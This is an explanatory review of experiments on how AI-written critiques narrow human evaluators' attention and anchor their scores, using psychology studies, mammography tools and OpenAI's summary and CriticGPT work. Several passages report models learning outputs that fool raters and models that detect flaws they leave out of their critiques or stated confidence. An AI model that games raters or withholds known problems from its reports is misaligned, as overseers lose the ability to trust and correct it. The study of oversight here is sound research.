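# How AI critiques steer what human evaluators notice and how they score

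## What it means for a critique to set the agenda

An AI critique is an AI model's list of problems in a piece of work, sometimes with an overall verdict or score. People who judge summaries, code, translations or scientific papers may have such a critique beside them while they decide. It can help them by pointing out problems they would have missed. It can also steer them, because they may check little beyond the listed problems and settle on a score close to the one the critique proposes. Experiments on the subject try to separate these two effects, which is hard even in a small review.

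Suppose someone has to score a one-paragraph summary of a news story about a warehouse fire. The summary has four flaws: it gets the date wrong by a day, names the wrong company as the owner, attributes the fire chief's remark to the mayor, and leaves out that two workers went to hospital. An AI critique points out only the first two, calls them minor, and gives the summary 7 out of 10. The person checks the date and the owner against the story, finds the critique right about both, and also scores the summary 7.

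The critic is the model that wrote the critique, and the evaluator is the person who scores (usually called a reviewer for code and papers, and an annotator for translations). The date and the owner are flagged flaws, meaning real flaws that the critique identifies. The misplaced remark and the injured workers are unflagged flaws, which are real but missing from the critique. Critic recall is the share of all real flaws that the critique identifies, which here is two out of four, or 0.5.

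One review can't show whether the critique steered this evaluator, who might have overlooked the injured workers or given a 7 anyway. Both kinds of steering are defined by comparison with a judgment that was never made. Attention narrowing means that evaluators find fewer of the unflagged flaws than they would have found with no critique. Verdict anchoring means that the overall score moves further toward the critique's verdict or tone than the critique's valid points justify. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) describes much the same pair of effects, warning that a detailed AI critique may shape human judgments through which issues it selects and how it presents them.

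For comparison, experimenters use an unaided condition, in which a group judges the same work without a critique. They also need to know where the flaws are, so they often insert some themselves, called planted flaws. Finally, they have to choose how to present the critique. They can show it next to the work or put it in the evaluator's own form as a pre-filled critique, which the evaluator can keep, edit, delete or extend.

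What evaluators notice and how they score can vary separately. Someone may find all four flaws and still move their score toward 7, or miss two of them and ignore the 7. *EduPanel* (2026), which tested an AI system that rates teaching videos, found a related difference. The researchers planted wrong ratings in the system's output and asked experts to check it. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors, compared with 10% of the correct ratings. Yet they revised only 21% of their own ratings on the planted items, barely more than the 17% they revised where the system was right. So a study that records only what people noticed can't replace one that records their scores.

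### Why evaluators get critiques at all

The argument for critiques is that checking a named flaw is usually easier than finding one. In the fire summary, checking the date means comparing one line with another, while discovering that the injured workers are missing means comparing the whole summary with the whole story. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, gave the example of a bug in code, and their key assumption was that judging the assistance is simpler than judging the work itself. If that holds, critiques can help people supervise AI models on tasks they could not evaluate well alone, a problem that researchers call scalable oversight. The early evidence was encouraging, since evaluators in that study found about 50% more flaws with critiques than without.

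A bad score can also affect how a model is trained, because developers often use human ratings as training data. They ask people to rate a model's outputs and then adjust the model so that its outputs earn higher ratings. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that models may learn to produce work that looks good to people but contains errors that people systematically fail to notice. OpenAI proposes critiques as a remedy.

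Scattered mistakes by evaluators tend to cancel out over thousands of ratings, but a consistent bias does not, and a model can learn it. If a critic catches wrong dates and names but often misses omissions, its readers may stop looking for omissions. A model trained on their ratings then isn't penalised for leaving out the injured workers. Saunders and colleagues trained one model both to write summaries and to criticise them, and expected the critic to recognise any mistake the writer could recognise. The critic presumably shares the writer's blind spots too, which is another reason to expect its gaps to be consistent.

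### Anchors and missing branches

Psychologists described both kinds of steering long before AI critiques existed. Verdict anchoring is named after the anchoring effect, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman made famous in 1974. People often estimate a quantity by adjusting from an initial value, and they usually adjust too little, so different starting points produce different estimates. *Judgment under Uncertainty* briefly reports the best-known demonstration, in which experimenters spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

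Another experiment from the same article is perhaps closer to reading a critique. High-school students had five seconds to estimate a product. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Nobody can finish in that time, so people multiply the first few terms and extrapolate. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending one, both far below the answer of 40,320. The students made their own anchors from unfinished calculations instead of being given them. An evaluator who confirms two listed flaws and then forms an overall impression is in a similar position, because the partial tally feels nearly complete.

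The classic example of attention narrowing is an experiment that Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1978. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) retells it with the instructions and full results. College students saw a fault tree, a chart that breaks a failure down into its possible causes, for a car that will not start. They estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each branch. One group saw six named branches plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees from which the experimenters had cut three of the six. Anyone in those groups who kept the missing causes in mind should have added those causes' share to "all other problems".

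| Share of starting failures (%) | Full tree (93 people) | Starting, ignition and mischief cut (29 people) | Battery, fuel and engine cut (26 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 43.2 | – |
| Starting system | 19.5 | – | 35.7 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 30.9 | – |
| Ignition system | 14.4 | – | 34.3 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 11.6 | – |
| Mischief | 5.1 | – | 7.3 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 14.0 | 22.7 |
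| "All other" if people had allowed for the cuts | – | 46.8 | 61.1 |

With the starting, ignition and mischief branches removed from the tree, the share people assigned to "all other problems" should have grown by 39 points, but it grew by about 6. Most of the missing share went to the remaining branches, and the battery's share rose from 26% to 43%. This happened even though the instructions stated that the main categories probably did not cover everything, which is roughly the disclaimer one would put on an AI critique. A second study replicated the result and also found that people given a pruned tree thought starting failures were less likely overall.

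Expertise helps somewhat. Slovic and colleagues described professional mechanics as almost as insensitive as lay people, but their data suggest the mechanics did slightly better. Mechanics with the pruned tree put 21.5% under "all other", where the estimates of mechanics with the full tree implied 44.1%. They therefore made about 41% of the necessary adjustment, compared with 16% for students on the same tree. The two groups had only 13 and 16 mechanics, too few to rely on this difference, but a later replication, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the domain were less biased and still adjusted too little.

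Why it happens is less settled. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. People may fail to think of causes that aren't shown (availability), they may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to (ambiguity), or they may trust that whoever drew the tree listed what matters (credibility). To tell these apart, Russo and Kolzow varied how credible the cover story was and separately observed how people came up with causes, to isolate availability.

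The old experiments make attention narrowing and verdict anchoring plausible, but they didn't test critiques, so they don't show how large either effect is when a person reads one. The students estimated frequencies from memory, whereas an evaluator can go through the actual work line by line. A wheel of fortune is also an arbitrary source of numbers, unlike a competent critic.

### Counting the catches

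For narrowing, a little arithmetic shows what to measure. Write *r* for critic recall, *a* for the acceptance rate (the share of flagged flaws that the evaluator agrees are flaws) and *u* for the catch rate on unflagged flaws. The share of all real flaws that ends up in the evaluation is then

total = *r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*u*

Let *h* be the share of flaws that evaluators catch unaided, and suppose, for illustration, that *h* = 0.5, *a* = 0.9, *u* = 0.1 and *r* = 0.6. Out of 100 flaws, the critic names 60, and the evaluators accept 54 of those. They find 4 of the other 40, for a total of 58, compared with the 50 they would have caught unaided. But if the 40 unflagged flaws are no harder to find than the rest, the evaluators would have caught about 20 of them unaided, so the critique raises total detection but reduces detection of the flaws it leaves out.

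Comparing only 0.58 with 0.50 would correctly show that critiques help, but it would miss how much more the critique could have helped. If the evaluators had read the list and then searched the rest as carefully as they do alone, *u* would have stayed at 0.5 and the total would have been 0.54 + 0.20 = 0.74. Narrowing therefore lowered the total by 16 points.

With a weaker critic the price exceeds the gain. Setting the total equal to *h* and solving for *r* gives the break-even recall:

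*r* = (*h* − *u*) / (*a* − *u*)

With the values above, the threshold is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. These evaluators therefore catch fewer flaws with a critic that names less than half of them than with no critic, and at a recall of 0.3 they would catch only 34 flaws in 100. The threshold depends on the evaluators. If they don't narrow their attention at all (*u* = *h*), the threshold is zero and any critic helps. If they accept only 70% of the critic's valid points, the threshold rises to 0.67.

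Actual recall can be close to such a threshold. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a benchmark, inserts four errors into each copy of a real scientific paper and records which ones AI reviewers detect. The pooled detection rate across the tested systems was between 45% and 50%, depending on how severe the worst of the other three errors was. With the invented values for *a*, *u* and *h*, a recall in that range gives a total between 0.46 and 0.50, so in this illustration the critique would either not help or do slight harm. Human reviewers may well find far fewer than half of the errors in a paper, however, and at *h* = 0.3 the break-even recall drops to 0.25.

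The formula is older than AI critiques. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, formulated it for a person who reads breast X-rays with a computer that marks suspicious areas. Their version gives the chance that the human misses a cancer rather than catches it. This is the chance that the human fails when the machine succeeds, times how often the machine succeeds, plus the chance that the human fails when the machine fails, times how often the machine fails. They had first considered a more optimistic model in which the person searches the film alone and only then looks at the computer's marks, so that a cancer goes undetected only if both miss it. In the terms used here, that model has no narrowing. They gave it up because nobody could be sure that readers work that way.

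The formula counts every flaw equally, so a missed casualty weighs as much as a wrong date. It leaves out false complaints, which an evaluator may accept, and the time that critiques save. It also treats *a* and *u* as fixed while *r* varies, which seems doubtful, because people who learn that a critic is thorough will probably search less on their own, so *u* falls as *r* rises.

### The same flaws, with and without help

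The hardest number to get right is the baseline for *u*. In the worked example, the difference between *u* = 0.1 and *h* = 0.5 counts as narrowing only if the unflagged flaws are as easy to find as the flagged ones, and often they won't be. Critics miss some flaws because those flaws are subtle, and subtle flaws are hard for people to find too. Strigini and colleagues expressed this as a covariance between the machine's chance of failing on a case and the person's chance of failing on it. When the covariance is high, the two tend to fail on the same cases.

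Suppose unaided evaluators find 77% of the flaws that the critic flags and 10% of those it doesn't. With a recall of 0.6, that averages out at about *h* = 0.5. If the same evaluators are then given the critique and *u* = 0.1, there has been no narrowing, even though *u* is far below *h*, because they already found only 10% of the unflagged flaws without the critique. To detect narrowing, an experimenter has to measure how often unaided evaluators find the particular flaws that the critique leaves out.

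*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) studied how film readers used a real tool of the kind Strigini and colleagues had modelled, which marks areas of an X-ray that deserve a look. The researchers deliberately assembled a set of 60 cases on which the tool did badly. Of the 30 cases with cancer, the tool had marked the cancer correctly in 10, marked only the wrong places in 11 and marked nothing in 9. Twenty film readers judged the cases with the tool's output. When the tool had marked nothing on a case with cancer, they correctly called the patient back only 21% of the time.

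The researchers could not tell whether the missing marks had misled the readers, who called back 21% of these cancers, or whether the cancers were nearly invisible. So they ran a second study in which 19 other readers judged the same films without the tool. Those readers called back 46% of the same cancers, a difference of 25 points, and 68% of all 30 cancers. Comparing 21% with 68% would have put the tool's effect at 47 points, nearly half of which came from these cancers being harder to detect.

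The remaining 25 points are decent evidence of narrowing, with some caveats. Experienced readers later judged that six of the cancers were probably undetectable on film, and excluding those reduces the gap to 21 points (33% against 54%). A bigger worry is that readers were not randomly assigned to use the tool. The readers without it seem to have been more willing to call patients back. They caught 90% of the correctly marked cancers, against 81% for the readers who could see the marks, and they wrongly recalled 14% of the healthy patients, against 10%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but if the 9-point gap on correctly marked cancers roughly reflects a general difference between the groups, about 16 points would be left for the effect of the missing marks. The set of films also contained far more cancers, and far more errors by the tool, than a clinic would see.

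The clinical trial that prompted this work found no significant effect of the tool on average. It had a better design, in which fifty readers saw every case both with and without the tool, but only about 16 of the 180 cases were cancers that the tool had missed. Readers can do worse on so few cases without noticeably changing the average.

Even a clean same-flaws comparison doesn't show why an evaluator missed a flaw. Some of Alberdi and colleagues' readers may have stopped searching early. Others may have seen something odd but decided it was harmless because it wasn't marked. In a later paper, *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) objected that the term "over-reliance" reflects possible misunderstandings of what happens. "Attention narrowing" is open to a similar objection, since it is defined by which flaws evaluators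 find, and they can miss flaws for reasons other than lost attention.

An evaluator with only ten minutes may be right to spend less of that time on sentences that a critic doesn't flag. If one sentence in five has a flaw, and the critic catches 60% of flaws with no false alarms, then an unflagged sentence has about a 9% chance of containing a flaw, down from 20%. Skimming those sentences becomes a problem if the evaluator treats 9% as zero, or if the critic tends to miss the flaws that matter most.

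### How far a verdict pulls the score

In *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks* (1995), Jacowitz and Kahneman described a way to measure anchoring. A calibration group estimates some quantities with no anchor, and the experimenters use the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates as the low and high anchors. Other people then say whether the true value is higher or lower than an anchor before making their own estimate. *What have I just done?* recounts one of their questions, about the length of the Mississippi. People who first considered whether it was longer or shorter than 2,000 miles gave larger estimates than people who first considered 70 miles.

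The anchoring index is the difference between the two groups' average answers divided by the difference between the anchors. For critiques, the anchors are verdicts. Suppose half the evaluators see the fire summary with a verdict of 3 and give it 4.2 on average, while the other half see a verdict of 7 and give it 5.4. The index is (5.4 − 4.2) / (7 − 3) = 0.3, so the scores moved three tenths of a point for each point of verdict. An index of 0 would mean the verdict had no influence, and 1 would mean the scores moved a full point for each point of verdict. The index for the wheel of fortune experiment, calculated from medians instead of averages, is 20 / 55, or about 0.36.

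A third group, which sees the list with no verdict, serves as the calibration group and shows how far each verdict shifted the scores. The index can't show this because it is 0.3 in both of the following cases. If the third group averages 4.8, the two verdicts shifted scores equally. If it averages 5.3, nearly all of the effect comes from the harsh verdict, and critics that lean harsh will distort scores more than critics that lean kind.

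All of this requires the listed flaws to stay the same while only the verdict changes, but outside the laboratory the flaws change too. A critique that ends in a 3 usually lists worse problems than one that ends in a 7, and an evaluator who scores lower after reading about worse problems is doing the job properly. If the list and the verdict vary together, the index mixes that legitimate response with anchoring, and no later analysis can fully separate them. A chapter on the *Anchoring effect* gives the example of a judge who has read the witness statements, the expert opinions and the penal code, and then hears the prosecutor demand 34 months. To measure the demand's effect, one would keep the file the same and change only the number. Testing the effect of tone likewise requires describing the same flaws harshly to one group and mildly to the other.

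Even then, an index above zero isn't necessarily an error by the evaluator. A critic's verdict may carry some information about the work, whereas a number from a wheel of fortune carries none about the United Nations. OpenAI found that its models were better at telling whether an answer was flawed than at writing out what the flaw was. A low score above a short list could therefore reflect a real problem that the list doesn't contain, and it is sensible for an evaluator to give it some weight. Experimenters can remove that information by assigning the verdicts at random, so that neither the 3 nor the 7 has anything to do with the summary. Any remaining pull then makes the scores worse, although the evaluators don't know that the verdicts are random and may have had decent reasons for going along with them.

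## Critiques of summaries: OpenAI's 2022 labeling experiment

In 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first large experiment on how AI critiques affect evaluators, and found that evaluators catch about 50% more flaws with critiques. They were testing whether critiques help, and did not report how often evaluators found flaws that the critiques hadn't flagged. But they recorded ratings as well as critiques, planted flaws in a third of the summaries and released the data, so their results also bear on whether critiques steer evaluators.

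### How the experiment worked

The evaluators were contractors whom OpenAI paid by the hour. Each got a passage, a question about it (such as "What happened to Yafa in the winter of 1990?") and a summary meant to answer it. The passages were short stories, Wikipedia articles and web pages, very roughly 1,500 to 3,000 words long. Evaluators wrote as many different critiques of the summary as they could, marked how severe each flaw was, and rated the summary from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning perfect.

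Every question came with three summaries. OpenAI's model wrote one, a person wrote an honest one, and the same person wrote a misleading one with a flaw meant to be hard to spot. Two evaluators judged each summary, one unaided and one with critiques, so each question had six conditions and six evaluators. None of the evaluators had seen the passage before.

The critic wrote eight critiques of the summary for the evaluators who had help. The software removed duplicates and sorted the rest by a helpfulness score, the model's estimate of how likely a person was to find the critique valid and helpful. Evaluators also saw these scores. They could click a button to copy any critique into their form and then edit it. This is close to giving them a pre-filled critique, except that they had to choose each item.

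Some of these choices probably made steering more likely. The critic had to produce complaints even about a perfect summary, so evaluators saw only criticism. Evaluators also had conflicting instructions to cover all possible critiques at least 90% of the time but read only as much of the passage as they needed to write the critiques. An evaluator who already had a list could look up the sentence behind each item and feel that they had read enough.

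The list was also less varied than its length suggests. Saunders and colleagues published random samples of critiques drawn in a similar way, including eight critiques of a summary of Noël Oakeshott's family. Five are the same complaint in slightly different words, that the children's names are missing, and those five have the highest helpfulness scores. An evaluator reading a list sorted by helpfulness would have read about the same omission five times before reaching anything else.

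### What evaluators found

| | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written summaries: share that evaluators criticised | 54% | 78% |
| Model-written summaries: mean rating | 5.6 | 4.9 |
| Misleading summaries: planted flaw found | 27% | 45% |
| Misleading summaries: share of critiques that were valid | 73% | 71% |
| Misleading summaries: valid critiques per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Misleading summaries: "valid and novel" critiques per summary | 0.18 | 0.24 |

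The planted flaws are the best evidence that the critiques really helped evaluators. Evaluators could report more critiques just by accepting whatever a model suggests, but here the person who wrote each misleading summary had recorded the intended flaw in advance and checked whether evaluators found it. In a commentary on OpenAI's paper, a former colleague of the team also called this the cleanest test in the study.

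The same authors judged whether the other critiques were valid. The valid share barely changed with help, but labelers wrote more critiques, so they also wrote more invalid ones. Dividing the number of valid critiques per summary by the valid share gives a total of about 0.85 critiques per summary without help and 1.35 with it. Invalid critiques therefore rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, and about a third of the additional critiques were invalid.

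Evaluators who saw AI critiques reported more flaws of every type and severity. The biggest increases were in minor flaws and omissions, and most of the AI's critiques were about omissions. Saunders and colleagues acknowledge that some of the critiques people found with help were fairly unimportant or nit-picky.

An earlier version of the experiment varied the number of critiques in the list. Evaluators found 0.74 flaws per summary with no critiques, 1.06 with four and 1.31 with eight. So evaluators who saw only four critiques left out flaws they would have reported if the list had included them, despite the instruction to be thorough. The flaws may have been hard to find, or the evaluators may have stopped looking.

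Evaluators spent 6.3 minutes per summary unaided, 5.8 with four critiques and 6.3 with eight. These similar totals don't show how much time went into searching the passage, because copying a critique takes a second and reading eight of them takes longer. The former colleague also found this control for time unsatisfying. Another variant highlighted the quotes behind each critique, which saved evaluators a little under a minute, but they found no more flaws. At least in that variant, they don't seem to have used the saved time to search further.

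### Why the ratings fell

The mean rating of model-written summaries fell by 0.7 points when evaluators saw critiques. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that the critiques changed how good evaluators thought the summaries were. The lower ratings could be more accurate, because unaided evaluators had missed real flaws, or too harsh, because reading a page of complaints leaves people with a worse impression than the complaints justify.

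When OpenAI collected critiques for training, its form required at least one critique for any rating below 7. Suppose the same rule applied here, and every summary without a critique got a 7. Then unaided evaluators gave 46% of the summaries a 7, and the other 54% must have averaged 4.4 to give an overall mean of 5.6. Assisted evaluators gave 22% a 7, and the other 78% averaged 4.3. On these assumptions, evaluators rated the summaries they criticised about equally in both conditions, and the mean rating fell almost entirely because assisted evaluators criticised more summaries.

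This fits the idea of a correction quite well. If an evaluator gives a summary a 7 because they didn't notice that it leaves out a major event, the 7 is the mistake. Unaided evaluators often missed the planted flaws.

But the size of the drop is a bit suspicious. About 24% of the summaries went from having no critique to having at least one. If those summaries account for the whole drop, they lost an average of 2.9 points and ended up at about 4.1, slightly below the average for summaries that unaided evaluators had criticised. That is a large loss, given that the largest increase was in minor flaws. Some of the drop probably came from summaries that already had one critique and gained another, so the true average loss for the newly criticised summaries should be smaller.

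The samples that Saunders and colleagues published from this experiment include such cases. They cover ten questions and 30 summaries, with two evaluators per summary. In six cases the unaided evaluator gave a 7 and wrote no critique. The evaluators with help gave five of these summaries a 5 and the other a 3. One of the 5s went to a summary of the duties of the Isle of Man Treasury. The evaluator's only complaint, copied from the list, was that the summary didn't identify the Treasury as the island government's finance department. The model had given that critique a helpfulness score of just 0.17.

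These six cases overstate the effect. The researchers sampled only questions where all three assisted evaluators had copied at least one critique, which nearly rules out a rating of 7. Choosing the cases with the most generous first opinions also makes second opinions look harsh, even when nothing has influenced them.

Critiques can also raise a score. In one case, the model's summary was blank for a question about what an article says is forbidden. The evaluator without critiques called this a critical omission and gave it a 2. The evaluator with critiques copied one about a single missing detail, added another detail, marked the flaw as medium and gave the blank summary a 5. The copied critique implied that the summary was incomplete rather than empty, and the evaluator apparently accepted this.

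Comparing honest and misleading summaries is a better way to tell whether critiques correct ratings or distort them. For each question, the same person wrote one of each. If critiques mainly inform evaluators, they should lower the ratings of misleading summaries more than those of honest ones. If seeing a list of faults makes evaluators rate any summary lower, both ratings should fall by the same amount. In the ten published samples, ratings fell from 5.4 to 4.9 for honest summaries and from 3.5 to 3.2 for misleading ones, so the gap shrank slightly. But ten questions are too few to settle this. One evaluator with access to critiques gave a misleading summary a 7 while marking its planted flaw as critical, which looks like a mistake. If the evaluator meant to give a 1, the gap grew from 1.9 to 2.3 points instead.

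The drop in ratings is probably part correction and part distortion. Evaluators with help found more real flaws, which justify lower ratings. But if the number of invalid critiques rose for ordinary summaries as it did for misleading ones, some ratings fell for no good reason, even if tone had no effect.

### What evaluators still wrote themselves

Saunders and colleagues don't report how many flaws assisted evaluators found on their own, which would help show whether the list narrowed their attention. They do report that most critiques in the assisted conditions were copied from the list using the button, and that the number copied was comparable to the total that unaided evaluators found. Evaluators edited only 15.3% of the critiques they copied.

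If evaluators wrote 100 critiques without help, they submitted about 150 with it. About 100 of those were copies, so evaluators wrote about 50 themselves, half as many as they wrote unaided. The number of copies is imprecise because "comparable" is a loose word, but copies were a majority of the 150, so evaluators can't have written more than 75 themselves, at least a quarter fewer than without help.

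Attention narrowing and simple substitution could both produce these numbers. Suppose unaided evaluators find 100 flaws, and the critic lists 50 of those plus 50 that they would have missed. Evaluators with the list copy all 100 instead of typing them, then write up the other 50 they would have found unaided, so they lose nothing. Now suppose the critic lists only 20 of the flaws that unaided evaluators find, plus 80 that they would have missed. Evaluators again copy all 100, but they find only 50 of the 80 flaws left for them to find on their own, so the list has made them miss 30. Both cases produce 100 copied critiques and 50 original ones.

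The list probably overlapped heavily with what people would have found anyway, which makes substitution more likely. The critic had learned by imitating critiques from the same pool of contractors, and Saunders and colleagues thought it unlikely to produce critiques that none of them would have written. But some of the published samples look like narrowing. One misleading summary described two Azerbaijani government bodies and falsely implied that one of them prevents crimes by judges. The unaided evaluator missed this but noticed that the summary left out duties of both bodies. The evaluator with help copied a critique about the judges and wrote nothing about the missing duties. Both gave the summary a 5. They were different people, so the second might have missed the omissions without help too.

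Evaluators wrote 0.24 "valid and novel" critiques per misleading summary with help and 0.18 without, but the difference is smaller than its standard error of about 0.08. Saunders and colleagues also never define "novel". If it meant that the critic hadn't listed the flaw, the higher count would be evidence against the idea that critiques narrow what evaluators notice. From the context, it most likely means a flaw other than the planted one, so the count would include critiques copied from the critic's list.

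The published totals for planted flaws don't show whether critiques narrowed the evaluators' search either. The earlier formula, *r*·*a* + (1 − *r*)·*u*, can fit the 45% total with or without narrowing, assuming that evaluators accept 90% of flagged flaws (*a* = 0.9) and that flagged and unflagged flaws are equally hard to find. If there was no narrowing, evaluators caught unflagged flaws at the unaided rate (*u* = 0.27), and the critic must have listed about 29% of the planted flaws. If evaluators found nothing beyond the list (*u* = 0), the critic must have listed 50%. Had the critic listed 50% and evaluators kept searching as they do alone, the total would have been about 59%.

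The missing number is how often the critic listed the planted flaw, and the released data should contain it. The data include the critiques that evaluators saw, copied and wrote, along with their ratings and the planted flaws. For each flaw that an unaided evaluator reported, one could check whether the critic listed it for that summary, then measure how often the evaluator with help reported the flaws that the critic did not list. This would require matching critiques that describe the same flaw in different words, which is tedious but feasible. With only one evaluator per condition, results for single summaries would be weak evidence, but the average over the whole dataset could be informative.

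Nobody seems to have published such an analysis. Other researchers have reused the critiques that OpenAI collected for training. *RL4F* (2023), for instance, used more than 14,000 of them to train a model that gives feedback, but didn't study how evaluators respond to that feedback.

A similar reanalysis of another experiment shows the kind of result one might find. In 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could chat with a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the transcripts in *Confirmation Bias*. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had sent fewer messages on average (4.5 versus 5.6), and accuracy was highest when they hadn't chatted at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred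 to the model, which can raise accuracy without any real checking. They found no such relationship between chatting and accuracy on questions about long stories.

### The comparison task that OpenAI dropped

Before the main experiment, Saunders and colleagues tried to show that critiques help people decide which of several answers is best, a kind of comparison often used in AI training. They treated the combined judgment of five unaided people as correct and tested whether critiques brought one person's judgment closer to it.

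The improvement was statistically significant with critiques written by people, but small and within the noise with critiques from the model. Critiques made comparisons faster, but measuring accuracy took so much labour that the team gave up on the task. The former colleague wrote that measuring speed and accuracy against careful readers would in some sense have been the clearest test, but would have taken a huge amount of human time.

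The result is weaker evidence against critiques than it seems, because five unaided people can all miss the same flaw. If a critique reveals that flaw and the evaluator correctly changes their mind, the test counts them as wrong. Still, human critiques helped measurably under the same rules, so the quality of the model's critiques was probably part of the problem. The study shows that the model's critiques helped evaluators find flaws, but not that they improved evaluators' choices.

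### Flaws that the critic recognised but didn't list

Even a perfectly attentive reader of critiques depends on what the critic includes in them. The model in the 2022 study could both write critiques and estimate the probability that a summary had any flaw. Saunders and colleagues wanted to know whether the critiques included everything the estimate was based on.

OpenAI compared a model's ability to detect flaws with its ability to critique them by using each to choose the better of two summaries. The first method chose the summary with the lower estimated probability of a flaw. In the second, the model wrote a critique of each summary, and a person's ratings of the critiques' validity and severity determined the choice. The probability estimates picked better summaries than the critiques did, and larger models did not close the gap. Showing people eight critiques per summary helped, but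 still seemed to fall short of the estimates.

Evaluators in the main experiment saw the model's prediction of how helpful each critique would be, but not its estimate of how likely the summary was to be flawed. The model could rate a summary as almost certainly bad and still produce only minor criticisms of it. If the flaws it fails to describe tend to be of one kind, such as a misreading of a story's mood, its lists of critiques will consistently omit that kind of flaw.

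It's less clear that the model "knew about" specific flaws, as OpenAI put it. Saunders and colleagues point out that a model might guess who wrote an answer from its style, and predict flaws because that person's answers tend to have them. In that case there is no hidden critique to extract. The gap also varied by task, appearing in a logic puzzle but reversing in addition and reading comprehension, perhaps because a flawless automatic checker judged the critiques in those tests.

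In OpenAI's later study of code critiques, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), researchers trained separate models to detect whether someone had tampered with code. In the 10% of cases where the largest detector was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. The researchers tentatively concluded that training a detector is not a good enough way to learn what a model knows, and left studying the gap to future work.

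Later research on other tasks has found similar gaps by looking at a model's reasoning or internal states. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025) tested models that read images and text on requests with a built-in problem, such as a contradiction. GPT-4o's written reasoning identified the problem in 40.9% of cases, but its final answer mentioned it in only 17.7%. Open-source models showed little or no gap, mostly because they failed to identify the problem.

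Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, trained a simple classifier on models' internal states to predict whether the models' reasoning was correct. It scored 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Yet the models' stated confidence was almost the same for wrong reasoning (4.55 out of 5) as for correct reasoning (4.87). The internal signal also didn't help to correct the errors it detected. These models were judging their own reasoning, not writing critiques for people, so the gap between internal signal and stated confidence may not be the same size in critiques.

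Part of the problem may be how people ask for a critique. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review* (2026) tested two models on scientific manuscripts with 145 known errors. The models found 12.1% of the errors when asked for an ordinary review and 22.2% when asked to verify the content. An evaluator who got the ordinary review could not have known that the same models could find nearly twice as many errors.

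## Pre-filled code critiques: OpenAI's CriticGPT study

Evaluators in the 2022 experiment had to click a button to add a critique to their form. Two years later, OpenAI ran a study on code in which the form already contained critiques when the evaluator opened it. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, reports the results and includes a small chart of what evaluators did with the pre-filled comments.

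CriticGPT is a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to find problems in code. Each critique is a list of comments, and each comment quotes a passage of the code. For one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens files only from a folder called "/safedir". Its code checked whether the file's path started with that name, and CriticGPT correctly noted that a folder with a longer name starting with "/safedir" would also pass. The critique also listed as a problem that the function opens files only for reading, and McAleese and colleagues thought the critique overstated the less serious problems. An evaluator whose form is pre-filled with this critique has to decide which parts to keep.

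The evaluators were contractors from the pool OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python. They took about fifty minutes per critique, compared with about six minutes per summary in the earlier study. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, though they declined only 4%.

Contractors planted some of the bugs by adding subtle errors to ChatGPT's code. They described each bug and checked that a critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, though OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. The other bugs were ChatGPT's own mistakes, which an earlier contractor had already spotted. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to catch.

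Other contractors then compared four critiques of the same code at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They saw a description of the known bug and rated whether each critique covered every clear and severe problem, contained nitpicks or described bugs that didn't exist. These ratings measure what people wrote about the code. McAleese and colleagues don't report how the assisted contractors scored the code, so this experiment bears on attention narrowing but not on verdict anchoring.

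### What people did with the comments

The chart shows how many times per critique, on average, contractors took each of four actions. It has no printed values, and its axis ends at two. Contractors commonly kept a comment unchanged or removed one, and less commonly edited a comment or added a new one.

Contractors often deleted comments, which shows that they didn't just accept the list as given. But the four actions take very different amounts of work. Keeping a comment takes none, and deleting one only requires judging it wrong or trivial. To add a comment, a contractor has to find a bug, locate the passage and explain the problem.

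People may report fewer errors when each report takes a little extra work. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check numbers that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables of company emissions. One version of the form required anyone who marked a number as wrong to type the right one. People who got that version marked fewer numbers as wrong and let more errors through. They also rejected fewer correct numbers, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% without the typing). The effect was small, but it suggests that some of CriticGPT's users may have noticed a bug missing from the pre-filled critique and not bothered to add it.

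### Filtering without extending

Contractors who had CriticGPT's help wrote more comprehensive critiques than contractors who worked alone, but no more comprehensive than CriticGPT's own. The contractors mostly contributed accuracy. The critiques they wrote with CriticGPT had fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than CriticGPT's own, though still more than those written by contractors alone.

With this filtering, the human-AI teams made fewer false claims than CriticGPT alone at a similar level of comprehensiveness. OpenAI couldn't get the same result by adjusting CriticGPT itself, because settings that made it miss fewer problems also made it report more false ones.

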